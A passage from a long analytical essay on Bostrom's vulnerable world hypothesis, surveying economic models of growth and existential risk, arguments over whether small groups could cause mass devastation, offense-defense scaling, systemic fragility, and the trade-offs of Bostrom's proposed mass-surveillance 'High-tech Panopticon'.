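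Wells's novel also inspired Szilard, which shows how describing dangers can lead people to them. Nielsen gives a more alarming example. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb could be very simple to make, but refused to describe the method. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Knowing that a solution existed seems to have been much of what he needed. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information, but Ćirković doesn't discuss this problem.

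Sometimes the knowledge needed to map a danger is the same knowledge needed to cause the disaster. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there and would seem absurd. But a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the sands alight, and the fire would sustain itself by breaking down the carbon dioxide, though Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry. The inhabitants could map this danger only after learning the chemistry that would let one of them start the fire.

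Keeping a detailed map secret would probably work for only a few years. Von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade", and that useful and harmful techniques are too close together for anyone to separate. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) and replies that a few years could be very valuable if better defences are on the way.

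A coarse map is easier to defend. Bostrom's advice not to work on laser isotope separation names a field without giving a method, and a funder can act on it. But even with a perfect map, people would still have to heed the warnings. In the example with ten independent groups, raising the share of black balls that carry a warning from 80 to 100 per cent lowers the overall risk only from 51 to 48 per cent.

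### What economists put in place of the urn

Economists were modelling dangerous invention before Bostrom's paper appeared, and he cites one of them, Charles Jones, in a footnote. Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016 is close to the plain urn, because the risk comes from the act of inventing. In such a model, stopping research makes people safer, but slowing it down doesn't if they eventually make the same discoveries. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a black ball, ten thousand draws give a 63 per cent chance of at least one, whether they take a century or a millennium.

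Leopold Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) reached a different result, that faster growth improves the odds of long-run survival. A reader on the EA Forum asked how this fitted with Bostrom's urn, where faster growth only brings the same balls out sooner, and compared the problem to walking or running through rain. Running keeps a person drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hang motionless in the air, the runner hits as many as the walker.

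The full model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with the danger of living with a given level of technology, such as having nuclear arsenals or a widespread ability to engineer viruses. At technology level *A*, the hazard rate *h* is the chance of an existential catastrophe per year. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk *H*, and the probability of never having a catastrophe is exp(−*H*).

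The time that a civilization spends at each level of technology is inversely proportional to how fast it moves. If *s* is that speed, then

*H* = ∫ (*h*/*s*) d*A*.

Doubling the speed *s* over some stretch of technology halves what that stretch adds to the cumulative hazard *H*. In an invented example, a stretch that takes fifty years at a hazard of 1 per cent a year adds 0.5 to *H*, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe during it is 61 per cent. At double speed it takes twenty-five years, and the chance rises to 78 per cent. If the hazard never falls towards zero, *H* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at either speed. Stopping doesn't prevent catastrophe either, because the hazard then stays at its current level for ever.

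So far nothing explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a share *x* of it. The hazard is

*h* = *k* *A*ᵅ *x*ᵝ,

where *k* is a constant, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. With *x* fixed, better technology is more dangerous. But suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles. If people double their consumption, *x* stays the same and the hazard doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount as before, *x* halves and the hazard falls by half.

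A poor society chooses extra consumption over safety. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives while the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the inverted U that economists use for inequality and pollution. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the hazard falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible. Faster growth then gets people through the most dangerous period sooner. In their December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

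The result depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable regardless of technology, so speeding up technology can turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one. They also consider risks from the act of inventing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the speed of progress, speed makes no direct difference, as in Jones's model and the plain urn. If it rises more steeply, because simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones, faster progress can increase the risk. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect in such cases ambiguous.

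The main difficulty with using this model against Bostrom is its planner. A planner who can set *x* for the whole world has already solved global governance and can stop individuals from ignoring the rules. A critic quoted in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* makes the related argument that states, however rich, may pursue dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. The model gives good reason to doubt that slower growth is always safer, but it doesn't show that a rich world would be safe while still in the semi-anarchic default condition.

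Other models give less support to the case for faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a representative person who weighs the gains from transformative AI against the risk of extinction. This person spends heavily on reducing the risk and in some cases would rather not develop the technology at all.

None of this work clearly derives from the urn metaphor. In their introduction, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Bostrom's writings of 2002 and 2014 and credit the later one with noting informally that slowing down can be a mistake, while Clancy starts from von Neumann.

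Clancy asks when the benefits of faster science outweigh the risk of bringing forward a "time of perils", in which more people can engineer deadly viruses. In his model, if there is no risk to civilization, the benefits are greater as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or some 12 million in a world of eight billion. Forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk are well below that threshold. Once he includes the end of civilization, the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes. He estimates that the subject experts' forecasts of annual extinction risk were 140 times those of the superforecasters, generalists with a good record on short-term questions. On the experts' figures, accelerating science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards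 the superforecasters' figures.

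## Is there good reason to believe that the world is vulnerable?

Bostrom isn't trying to prove the hypothesis, but his paper contains a fairly complete argument for one part of it, the Type-1 danger from individuals and small groups:

1. Some future technology gives a great many people the power to kill on a huge scale.
2. People vary so much that a small fraction of them would do almost anything, however cruel or self-defeating.
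3. The threat of punishment doesn't deter everyone in that fraction.
4. In a large population even a tiny fraction is a lot of people, and states can't reliably stop them all.

If all four are true, devastation is extremely likely unless policing becomes almost perfect. Bostrom thinks the second step nearly follows from the law of large numbers, provided a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city. The motive could be hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Once somebody had destroyed a city, everyone else would know it was possible.

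His guess of one in a million implies that 8,000 people worldwide could not be deterred. If each had a city-destroying bomb and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be lost. If each instead had a weapon that could kill billions, stopping 99.99 per cent would still leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one person succeeded. But if only one person in a thousand has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to malice, only eight of the 8,000 could act. Eight attempts to start a pandemic might still devastate civilization, though eight bombs would not.

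The argument doesn't depend much on the one-in-a-million guess. Bostrom supposes that a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, and he treats five levels of destructiveness as roughly equally likely. The table shows how many attackers it would take to reach his threshold of 1.2 billion deaths.

| Deaths one person can cause | People needed to reach 1.2 billion | Share of world population |
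|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 67 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 670 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |

A residual of 8,000 or even 4,000 people is enough to cause devastation in every row. Preventing devastation in even the mildest case would require shrinking the residual by more than 85 per cent. Halving it would help only against weaker technologies that need between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, which is why Bostrom expects so little from it. The same reasoning applies if his guess is far too high. If the true figure were one in a hundred million, the remaining 80 people would still be enough in three of the five rows.

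### Who would do it?

The evidence that some people would use weapons of mass destruction is better than the evidence about how many would. Bostrom points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and to al-Qaeda. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. He also mentions hackers who disable city services for ransom, though he accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

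None of this gives a rate, and it mixes people who would destroy a city with people who would destroy civilization. An extortionist wants to survive to collect the money, and a terrorist group with a political cause presumably doesn't want to kill its own supporters. So the number of people willing to use a weapon probably falls as the weapon becomes deadlier. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the deadliest weapons in the table need only one or two users.

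People who want such a weapon may also be unable to get one. Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have possessed a nuclear weapon. The difficulty of acquiring one has so far done much to protect cities from people like these. The argument is most open to attack at its first step, which concerns what technology will make easy.

### Hanson's missing data

In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson acknowledged that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is in fact vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were then warning that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not seen a data series that showed this trend for any of these harms.

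He later added two remarks in support. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's in Oxford, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

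Lethality per dollar is an odd measure for this purpose, though, because a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much harm a small group can do with the money and skill it can get. Nielsen calculates that an American B83 thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive yield in 2023 dollars, less than the roughly $50,000 that the same energy would cost as electricity. But a small group couldn't buy a single kiloton at that price, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion. Sandberg's point about support teams is therefore the stronger one. A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay development costs, so a small group could get a weapon from a poorly guarded arsenal without any new invention.

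Two kinds of data would help to test the claim:

- The deaths caused each year by the deadliest attack that five or fewer people carried out, as a share of world population. Researchers would have to count failed attempts as well, because better policing could hide a growing capability.
- The money, time and training a small team would need to cause some fixed amount of harm, say 10,000 deaths. If that price fell steadily, there would be a trend even if nobody had yet carried out an attack.

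The first series would be of little use for estimating the risk of the worst cases. Even if no small group has killed a million people in eighty years, the yearly chance of such an attack could still be nearly 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Nor could the series be used to predict a sudden discovery. In the "easy nukes" story, a chart of attacks by lone individuals would have shown no sign of danger before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

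So Hanson's objection works best against people who say the danger is already growing. It applies only partly to Bostrom, whose hypothesis doesn't need a steady trend. But Bostrom does expect that some black balls would at first require specialist equipment and take several years to come within the reach of an average person, and those should show up in the second series.

Hanson's other objection draws on the legal maxim "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law to suit extreme cases, and he suspects that policy goes wrong in the same way when people reason from very unlikely disasters. Extreme scenarios can favour either more governance or less, and they may be very hard to weigh against each other. He adds that existing institutions handle such scenarios especially badly, citing the policy world's response to fears about nanotechnology.

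The warning about weighing is sound, since a permanent world tyranny is also an extreme scenario. But the maxim depends on the disaster being unlikely, which is the point in dispute. If the hypothesis is true, devastation is the normal result of continuing as we are, so the maxim can't settle anything until someone has estimated how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen thinks the disagreement is fundamentally about whether there are "recipes for ruin", instructions that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. For most of his life he implicitly assumed there were none. He believed that society should pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive basic research should continue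 indefinitely, though he doesn't know what should replace it, or when.

Nielsen's main reason is that nature has surprised knowledgeable people before. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, yet he said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen finds the mistake understandable. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry. Without knowing a good deal of modern physics, nobody would expect that to destroy a city.

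Nielsen names fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics as discoveries or events that people could hardly have predicted. Their unpredictability is a good reason not to trust a feeling that recipes for ruin are impossible, but it is weaker evidence that they exist. Fire is easy to start, but towns have learned to contain it. Nuclear weapons are immensely destructive, but even the crude bomb that Ted Taylor thought simple needed plutonium, which governments control. Pandemics have killed millions, but nobody designed them, so they don't show that an amateur could design one. None of the three has all the properties of a recipe for ruin, although the obvious worry is that an engineered pathogen could.

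Nielsen acknowledges that much of this rests on intuition. Physicists, chemists and biologists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce startling results, from superfluids to chain reactions, so they tend to take seriously what may remain undiscovered in nature. Economists are trained differently and have other instincts. He also expected people either to believe in recipes for ruin or not, but found a third group who would rather not discuss the question. He thinks that in practice they side with the optimists without having to defend the position.

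Nielsen calls the optimists' view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. He deliberately doesn't make this the exact opposite of Bostrom's claim, and he sees a range of positions in between. His wording also allows both claims to be true. If some invention were certain to kill two billion people but could not end civilization, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's. Optimists and pessimists may therefore disagree partly about how bad an outcome has to be for the world to count as vulnerable.

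### Can defence keep up?

A more hopeful reply is that technology improves defences as well as weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their article, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, appeared in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019.

Earlier scholars often described the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. A fixed ratio implies that the attacker would need $6 million to beat a defender who spends $2 million, which Garfinkel and Dafoe argue is often false. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*, and ask how the ratio of *A* to *D* needed for a given level of success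 changes as *D* grows.

Their simplest example is a wall. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers go round it, so extending it along the whole border makes it much more than twice as good. In 1940 Germany invaded France across the Belgian border, which France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not cover.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model ground invasions and cyberattacks on undiscovered software flaws. In both models, when investment is low, growth on both sides helps the attackers, who find gaps that the defenders have missed. When investment is high, further growth helps the defenders, who end up covering nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

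An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. An attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender misses, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. When *p* is 10 per cent, attacks succeed 61 per cent of the time. When *p* is 50 per cent, they succeed 94 per cent of the time. When *p* is 99 per cent, they succeed only about 10 per cent of the time, even though the attacker is still as good at finding flaws as the defender.

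This pattern counts against the belief that better technology must favour destruction. It doesn't refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it includes a period in which attackers gain, and one such period could be enough to devastate civilisation. The danger rises before it falls, as in the economists' "existential risk Kuznets curve".

Defenders also gain the eventual advantage only under certain conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't meet them, while defence against swarms of drones might. Even a defence that stops nine attacks in ten, which would work very well against burglars, would fail against 80 people who each had a pathogen that could kill billions. Anyone relying on this reply would have to show that the particular technology favours defenders early enough and by a wide enough margin.

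### Collapse without a black ball

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, thinks civilization could collapse without any single dangerous invention. Within weeks of Hanson's post, he wrote up the idea in a draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), and he later developed it in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), published in the journal *Futures*. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

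Manheim starts with a simple model. If a system needs all of its *N* parts to work, and part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *Fₙ*).

If a system needs all of its hundred parts to work, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, the system has about a 10 per cent chance of failing that year. With a thousand parts, the chance is 63 per cent. An old family farm needed people, a blacksmith and draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialized chips and distant servers, and its neighbours are also affected when one of these fails.

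The model is too simple, as Manheim says, because real systems have backups and substitutes. He adds three conditions for a wider collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler methods because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired. Failures must be rare enough that systems grow too complex for anyone to repair. And one failure must trigger others, or many systems must share a weak point.

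Manheim's evidence for these conditions comes partly from supply chains. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers that had tried to spread their risks discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut. Manheim also cites research on consumer-goods, health-care and manufacturing firms in which 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers depended on the same supplier further up the supply chain. He also suggests that moderate spending on safety can make matters worse by preventing the small failures that would have exposed a weakness, so that the eventual failure hits a larger and more tangled system.

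But a shortage of metallic paint is far less serious than the death of 15 per cent of humanity. The examples show that hidden dependence is common, but not that it is growing towards a global collapse. Manheim names developments that would prove him wrong, such as technologies that favour robustness in every critical field, resources so plentiful that robustness becomes easy to provide, or better ways of finding weaknesses in advance. He concedes that engineers have already made computer networks robust, though only against the faults they expected.

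Manheim presents his hypothesis as a "subclass or example" of Bostrom's, and proposes it as a fifth kind of vulnerability. It may not need its own category, because it is very close to a Type-2b vulnerability. Each firm saves money by cutting spare capacity, and together the firms make everyone less safe. Manheim himself compares this to climate change.

The fragile world hypothesis adds to the case for vulnerability and conflicts with the vulnerable world hypothesis, if at all, only over remedies. Manheim thinks global governance and restrictions on technology could help, but that preventive policing and changes in people's motives would not, because nobody in his scenario is trying to do harm. He most wants research into technologies that make systems resilient. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* connects his idea with the "global polycrisis", in which crises in several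 systems become entangled and make each other worse.

### Accidents in physics

Type-0 vulnerabilities don't need ill will either. Bostrom describes them in a footnote as the limiting case of Type-1, with the number of malicious people reduced to zero. In 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticized the official assessments of whether collider experiments could create dangerous strange matter. He looks back on the dispute in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), without using Bostrom's terms.

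Kent recalls that colleagues resisted even the basic point that a risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. An upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, multiplied by the world's population, allows an expected loss of about 100,000 lives, and vastly more if future generations count. He thinks physicists who argued today that a risk is acceptable if its probability is small enough would face much stronger opposition, because research on existential risk has grown.

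The 2 in 100,000 was an upper limit, so the true risk could have been far smaller or zero. But a safety argument is only as reliable as the people who make it. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is wrong. If it is wrong, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. This invented example shows why Bostrom worries more about a hidden flaw in the calculations than about the tiny risk calculated.

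Kent also warns against the opposite mistake of taking every imaginable disaster seriously. Anyone can invent endless disasters with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, and people who took them all seriously could never make a decision. Before acting on one, he says, they need to be confident that its probability is above some lower limit, and to compare it with other dangers. The strange-matter scenario has no such lower limit. It deserves an independent check before an experiment, but it is poor evidence that the world is vulnerable.

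Kent's essay also argues more directly against "easy nukes". He sees no plausible reason to expect that physicists will find a transformative new source of energy in the next thirty years or so, perhaps one that would also allow cheap and devastating radiation weapons. The progress of subatomic physics since the 1930s counts against it, as do nearly all the serious theories about what lies beyond current particle physics. This is one physicist's judgment and covers only a few decades, but it is the kind of evidence the thought experiment lacks, and it makes a black ball seem less likely to come from physics than from biology.

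### Could anything refute the hypothesis?

The hypothesis is only that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", so thirty years without a disaster would not disprove it. Nielsen concludes that it isn't testable in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. Even a disaster wouldn't fully confirm it, he argues, since one catastrophe doesn't show that catastrophe was nearly inevitable. Manheim adds that proving no black ball exists would not refute it either, because harmless-looking inventions could still accumulate and make the world fragile.

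The hypothesis is meaningful even though it is very hard to refute. The claim that there is life elsewhere in the galaxy is also very hard to refute, but astronomers can still find evidence that makes it more or less likely. Nielsen thinks the same is true of the claim that the world is vulnerable.

The definition's lack of a deadline causes a more practical problem. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war big enough to count as devastation is 0.1 per cent a year. Over 3,000 years, the chance of at least one such war is about 95 per cent, so on a literal reading today's arsenals might already make devastation "extremely likely", and the hypothesis would be true without any new invention. Bostrom evidently means something stronger, since he counts nuclear weapons as a gray ball. When he describes a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, he expects it to destroy civilization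 "within a few years", but his definition includes no such period.

A version of the hypothesis with dates and quantities would be easier to judge. Someone might claim, for example, that by 2050 five people with ordinary scientific training and $100,000 will be able to kill ten million people, and that existing defences will not stop them. Biologists could argue about that claim with evidence, and it could turn out to be false. A series of such false predictions would not refute Bostrom's general claim, but it would be a reason to give it less weight.

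## Does the hypothesis justify mass surveillance?

The most disputed remedy in the paper is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck and officers check whatever the software flags as suspicious. Bostrom describes it in more detail than the headlines suggested. The software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and an officer who is unsure can ask for a better view. Wearers face arrest or some other penalty only if they ignore repeated warnings. They may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

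The scheme also has privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Both software and people monitor the officers. In one variant, the software sends an anonymous clip to a hundred random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. In another, only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

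Bostrom's figure of $140 per person per year is an assumption about how far prices might fall, rather than a total built up from the cost of cameras or wages. For eight billion people it comes to $1.12 trillion a year. A rough check on staffing suggests that the figure isn't absurd. If the software referred each person to an officer once a month and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take two hours per person per year, or enough work for about 8 million full-time officers. Half of the $140 would pay them $35 an hour. But every extra false alarm adds to the cost, so the total depends heavily on how well the software can tell a plotter from everybody else.

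### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Bostrom guesses that one person in a million is undeterrable, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the software spotted all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate no higher than 0.01 per cent.

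A rate of 0.1 per cent is also a more generous assumption than it appears, because the tags monitor people continuously. If the software assessed each person once a day with that error rate, about 31 per cent of innocent people, or nearly 2.5 billion, would set off at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the total at 8 million a year, the software could wrongly flag an innocent person only once in roughly 365,000 daily assessments.

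The best reply is that a false alarm needn't put anyone in prison. In the vignette, an officer first takes a look and perhaps asks a question. If officers quickly cleared 99 per cent of the 8 million, only ten innocent people per plotter would remain under suspicion. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of barring people under weak suspicion from buying the necessary equipment and materials, but leaving them otherwise free.

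Officers who clear innocent people quickly will also clear some plotters. If they wrongly cleared one plotter in a hundred, 80 would be free, which is far too many if each can make a pathogen that kills billions. Avoiding such mistakes would mean accepting many false alarms.

The number of innocent people who would come under suspicion depends on what preparing an attack looks like. Bostrom asks whether officers could distinguish such preparation from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. In his "easy nukes" scenario, a nuclear weapon can be made from glass, metal and a battery, so a person repairing a torch beside a window might look like a bomb-maker. The authorities could investigate such people endlessly, or ban the ordinary activity and criminalise people who had done nothing wrong.

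### Why build it before the danger appears?

Bostrom argues that there may be no time to build a mass surveillance system if governments wait until they know it is necessary, as most people would prefer. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper in *Science*, and a blogger in search of page views explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or hours to act, while the surveillance system would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support.

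Bostrom's compromise is to build the system early but use very little of its power. He thinks having the capacity would be enough to remove one feature of the semi-anarchic default condition. He also quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of and would be a powerful tool for any later government that wanted to misuse them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one creates a risk even if nobody intends to misuse it.

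Bostrom has two suggestions for limiting the risk. One is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and officials see only the information they legitimately need. The other is to begin a careful project in a calm period, which might prevent a reckless one begun in a panic and so make totalitarianism less likely overall. He leaves open how well the safeguards would work in practice. In a footnote he adds that even an uncorrupted system might inspire others to build systems without the same democratic safeguards.

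Another difficulty with keeping mass surveillance on standby, Bostrom points out, is that nobody could make the system fully reliable overnight or be sure of its reliability without running it at full scale. A government would therefore have to watch everybody to find out whether the system worked.

The timing argument also weakens a common defence of the paper, that critics overlook that its claim is conditional. The defence is accurate about the text. Ćirković, who is critical of surveillance, says in a note that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only "in proportion to the magnitude of the threat". On this reading, something like the Panopticon is necessary only if the world turns out to be unlucky.

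Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, overlooks the condition in places. He reads Bostrom as saying that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires the surveillance of everyone on Earth. But Bostrom makes the strength of the reason proportional to the probability, so a small credence gives only a weak reason. Tabarrok also quotes a sentence in which Bostrom calls it "unacceptable" for even one state to go without continuous surveillance. That sentence is about a pathogen so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions, and it allows for "whatever other mechanisms" would prevent such use.

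Still, if the system must exist before the danger is visible, governments would have to decide whether to build it while the hypothesis was still uncertain. If they built it and the urn contained no black ball, people would have lost their privacy and risked tyranny for very little.

### What else would the tags record?

An obvious worry about the tags is selective enforcement. Most people break some minor law, and the police could never prosecute every offence that eight billion tags recorded. They would have to choose, and an official who wanted to punish a critic could nearly always find an offence. A government could also create new crimes, such as joining a peaceful protest, and would already have evidence against people who had done so.

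Bostrom can reply that his argument supports only the capacity to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and that hiding people's identities would protect them the rest of the time. He also thinks better detection could reduce the need for harsh penalties.

The reply is less convincing given how Bostrom justifies the system's cost. He claims it would plausibly pay for itself through its use in regular law enforcement, where he expects it to nearly eliminate many forms of crime. Murder and robbery would meet the test of near-universal condemnation, but many other offences wouldn't. The tag also can't record only serious crimes, since the software has to examine everything to recognize them. The limits would therefore depend on rules and software, which a later government could change without replacing the cameras.

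People might also change their behaviour even if no official threatens them. Bostrom expects that if everyone felt permanently "on the record", many would become "blandly conventional" and avoid saying anything provocative.

### When is tyranny the greater danger?

Bostrom had listed lasting tyranny as an existential risk before he wrote the paper. In an earlier Gizmodo interview, *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction*, he explained that surveillance technology could make it much easier for an oppressive regime to weed out dissidents. Past tyrannies eventually fell, but one with such tools might be permanent.

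Anyone who wants to build the system therefore has to weigh one catastrophe against another. Suppose that it would cut the risk of devastation by 5 percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by 3. If *D* is how bad devastation would be and *T* is how bad tyranny would be, the system is worth building only if

0.05 × *D* > 0.03 × *T*,

which means that tyranny must be less than about 1.7 times as bad as devastation. The limit would be lower still if the calculation included what surveillance costs people when nothing goes wrong.

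A tyranny need not be especially monstrous to reach that limit. At Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 1.2 billion people die. If each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the loss is 48 billion years of life. A world tyranny that took away a fifth of the value of eight billion people's lives for fifty years would be equivalent to losing 80 billion years, about 1.7 times as much. These numbers are crude and leave out the economic collapse and grief that would follow 1.2 billion deaths. The comparison also depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts.

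The 5-point gain also depends on the hypothesis. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a Type-1 vulnerability will devastate civilization, and surveillance would halve it, the gain is 5 points. If the chance is only 2 per cent, the gain is 1 point. The added risk of tyranny is 3 points in both cases, because the government builds the same system, so the 1-point gain outweighs that risk only if tyranny is less than a third as bad as devastation.

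Tabarrok thinks the risk of tyranny would be large. He hopes to persuade people who care only about catastrophes, so he argues only about those and leaves aside the ordinary value of freedom. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. Of all man-made disasters, those caused by states have come closest to Bostrom's threshold.

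Tabarrok's main argument is about incentives. A surveillance state could do its job only by staying in power, so it would have a motive to crush dissent and blame scapegoats for its failures. It would hold back harmless inventions as well as dangerous ones, because new industries create new groups who demand a share of power, as merchants and industrialists once did in feudal Europe. It would also want weapons and artificial intelligence for itself. Tabarrok expects it to search the urn for black balls, since the technologies that frighten rebels most are also the most destructive.

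Bostrom concedes part of this in a footnote. Mass killing usually harms a ruler today because it provokes revolts and ruins the economy. But if an AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace workers, a ruthless government would have less to lose. Bostrom classes this as a special case of Type-2a. The systems that protected people from lone attackers might therefore leave them vulnerable to their own rulers. He adds that the same technology could weaken the motive for killing, since rulers could keep power without killing and a richer economy could easily support everyone.

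Tabarrok's argument is weakest where he claims that repression could lead to mass death. He guesses that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent the regime, and says that executing dissenters could then be a catastrophe in itself. Most people who resent a government never rebel, though, and rulers who could see every plot would have less need for terror than the Khmer Rouge, who had no such technology. However, a regime that seldom needed to kill anyone could also last much longer.

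He also denies that surveillance is the only protection. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems might defeat an engineered pathogen, and he thinks faster invention makes such antidotes more likely to arrive in time. His simplest case is an urn that holds one black ball and its antidote. If people draw the balls one at a time in random order, the black ball comes out first half the time, but if they draw both together, the antidote is always there when the black ball appears.

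Even after a vaccine is invented, however, manufacturers have to produce billions of doses and health services have to deliver them, whereas an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. If the vaccine did arrive in time, the pathogen wouldn't have counted as a Type-1 vulnerability. Tabarrok and Bostrom disagree here mainly about whether any weapon will be cheap enough, and hard enough to defend against, to qualify, which is a question for biologists and engineers.

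### The Ye Wenjie effect

A surveillance state might create some of the people it was meant to catch, even if it never turned on its citizens. Ćirković names this danger after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the military later recruits her for a secret radio base. When a message from another planet warns humanity to stay silent, she answers it and invites an invasion because she has come to despise the human race.

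Ćirković proposes that "a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual is radicalized by totalitarianism", by which he means both repressive governments and totalitarian ideologies. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people, makes the world more vulnerable, and so appears to justify more surveillance. He would rather oppose totalitarianism and deradicalize potential attackers. He doesn't expect this to eliminate them, but he thinks it would buy time.

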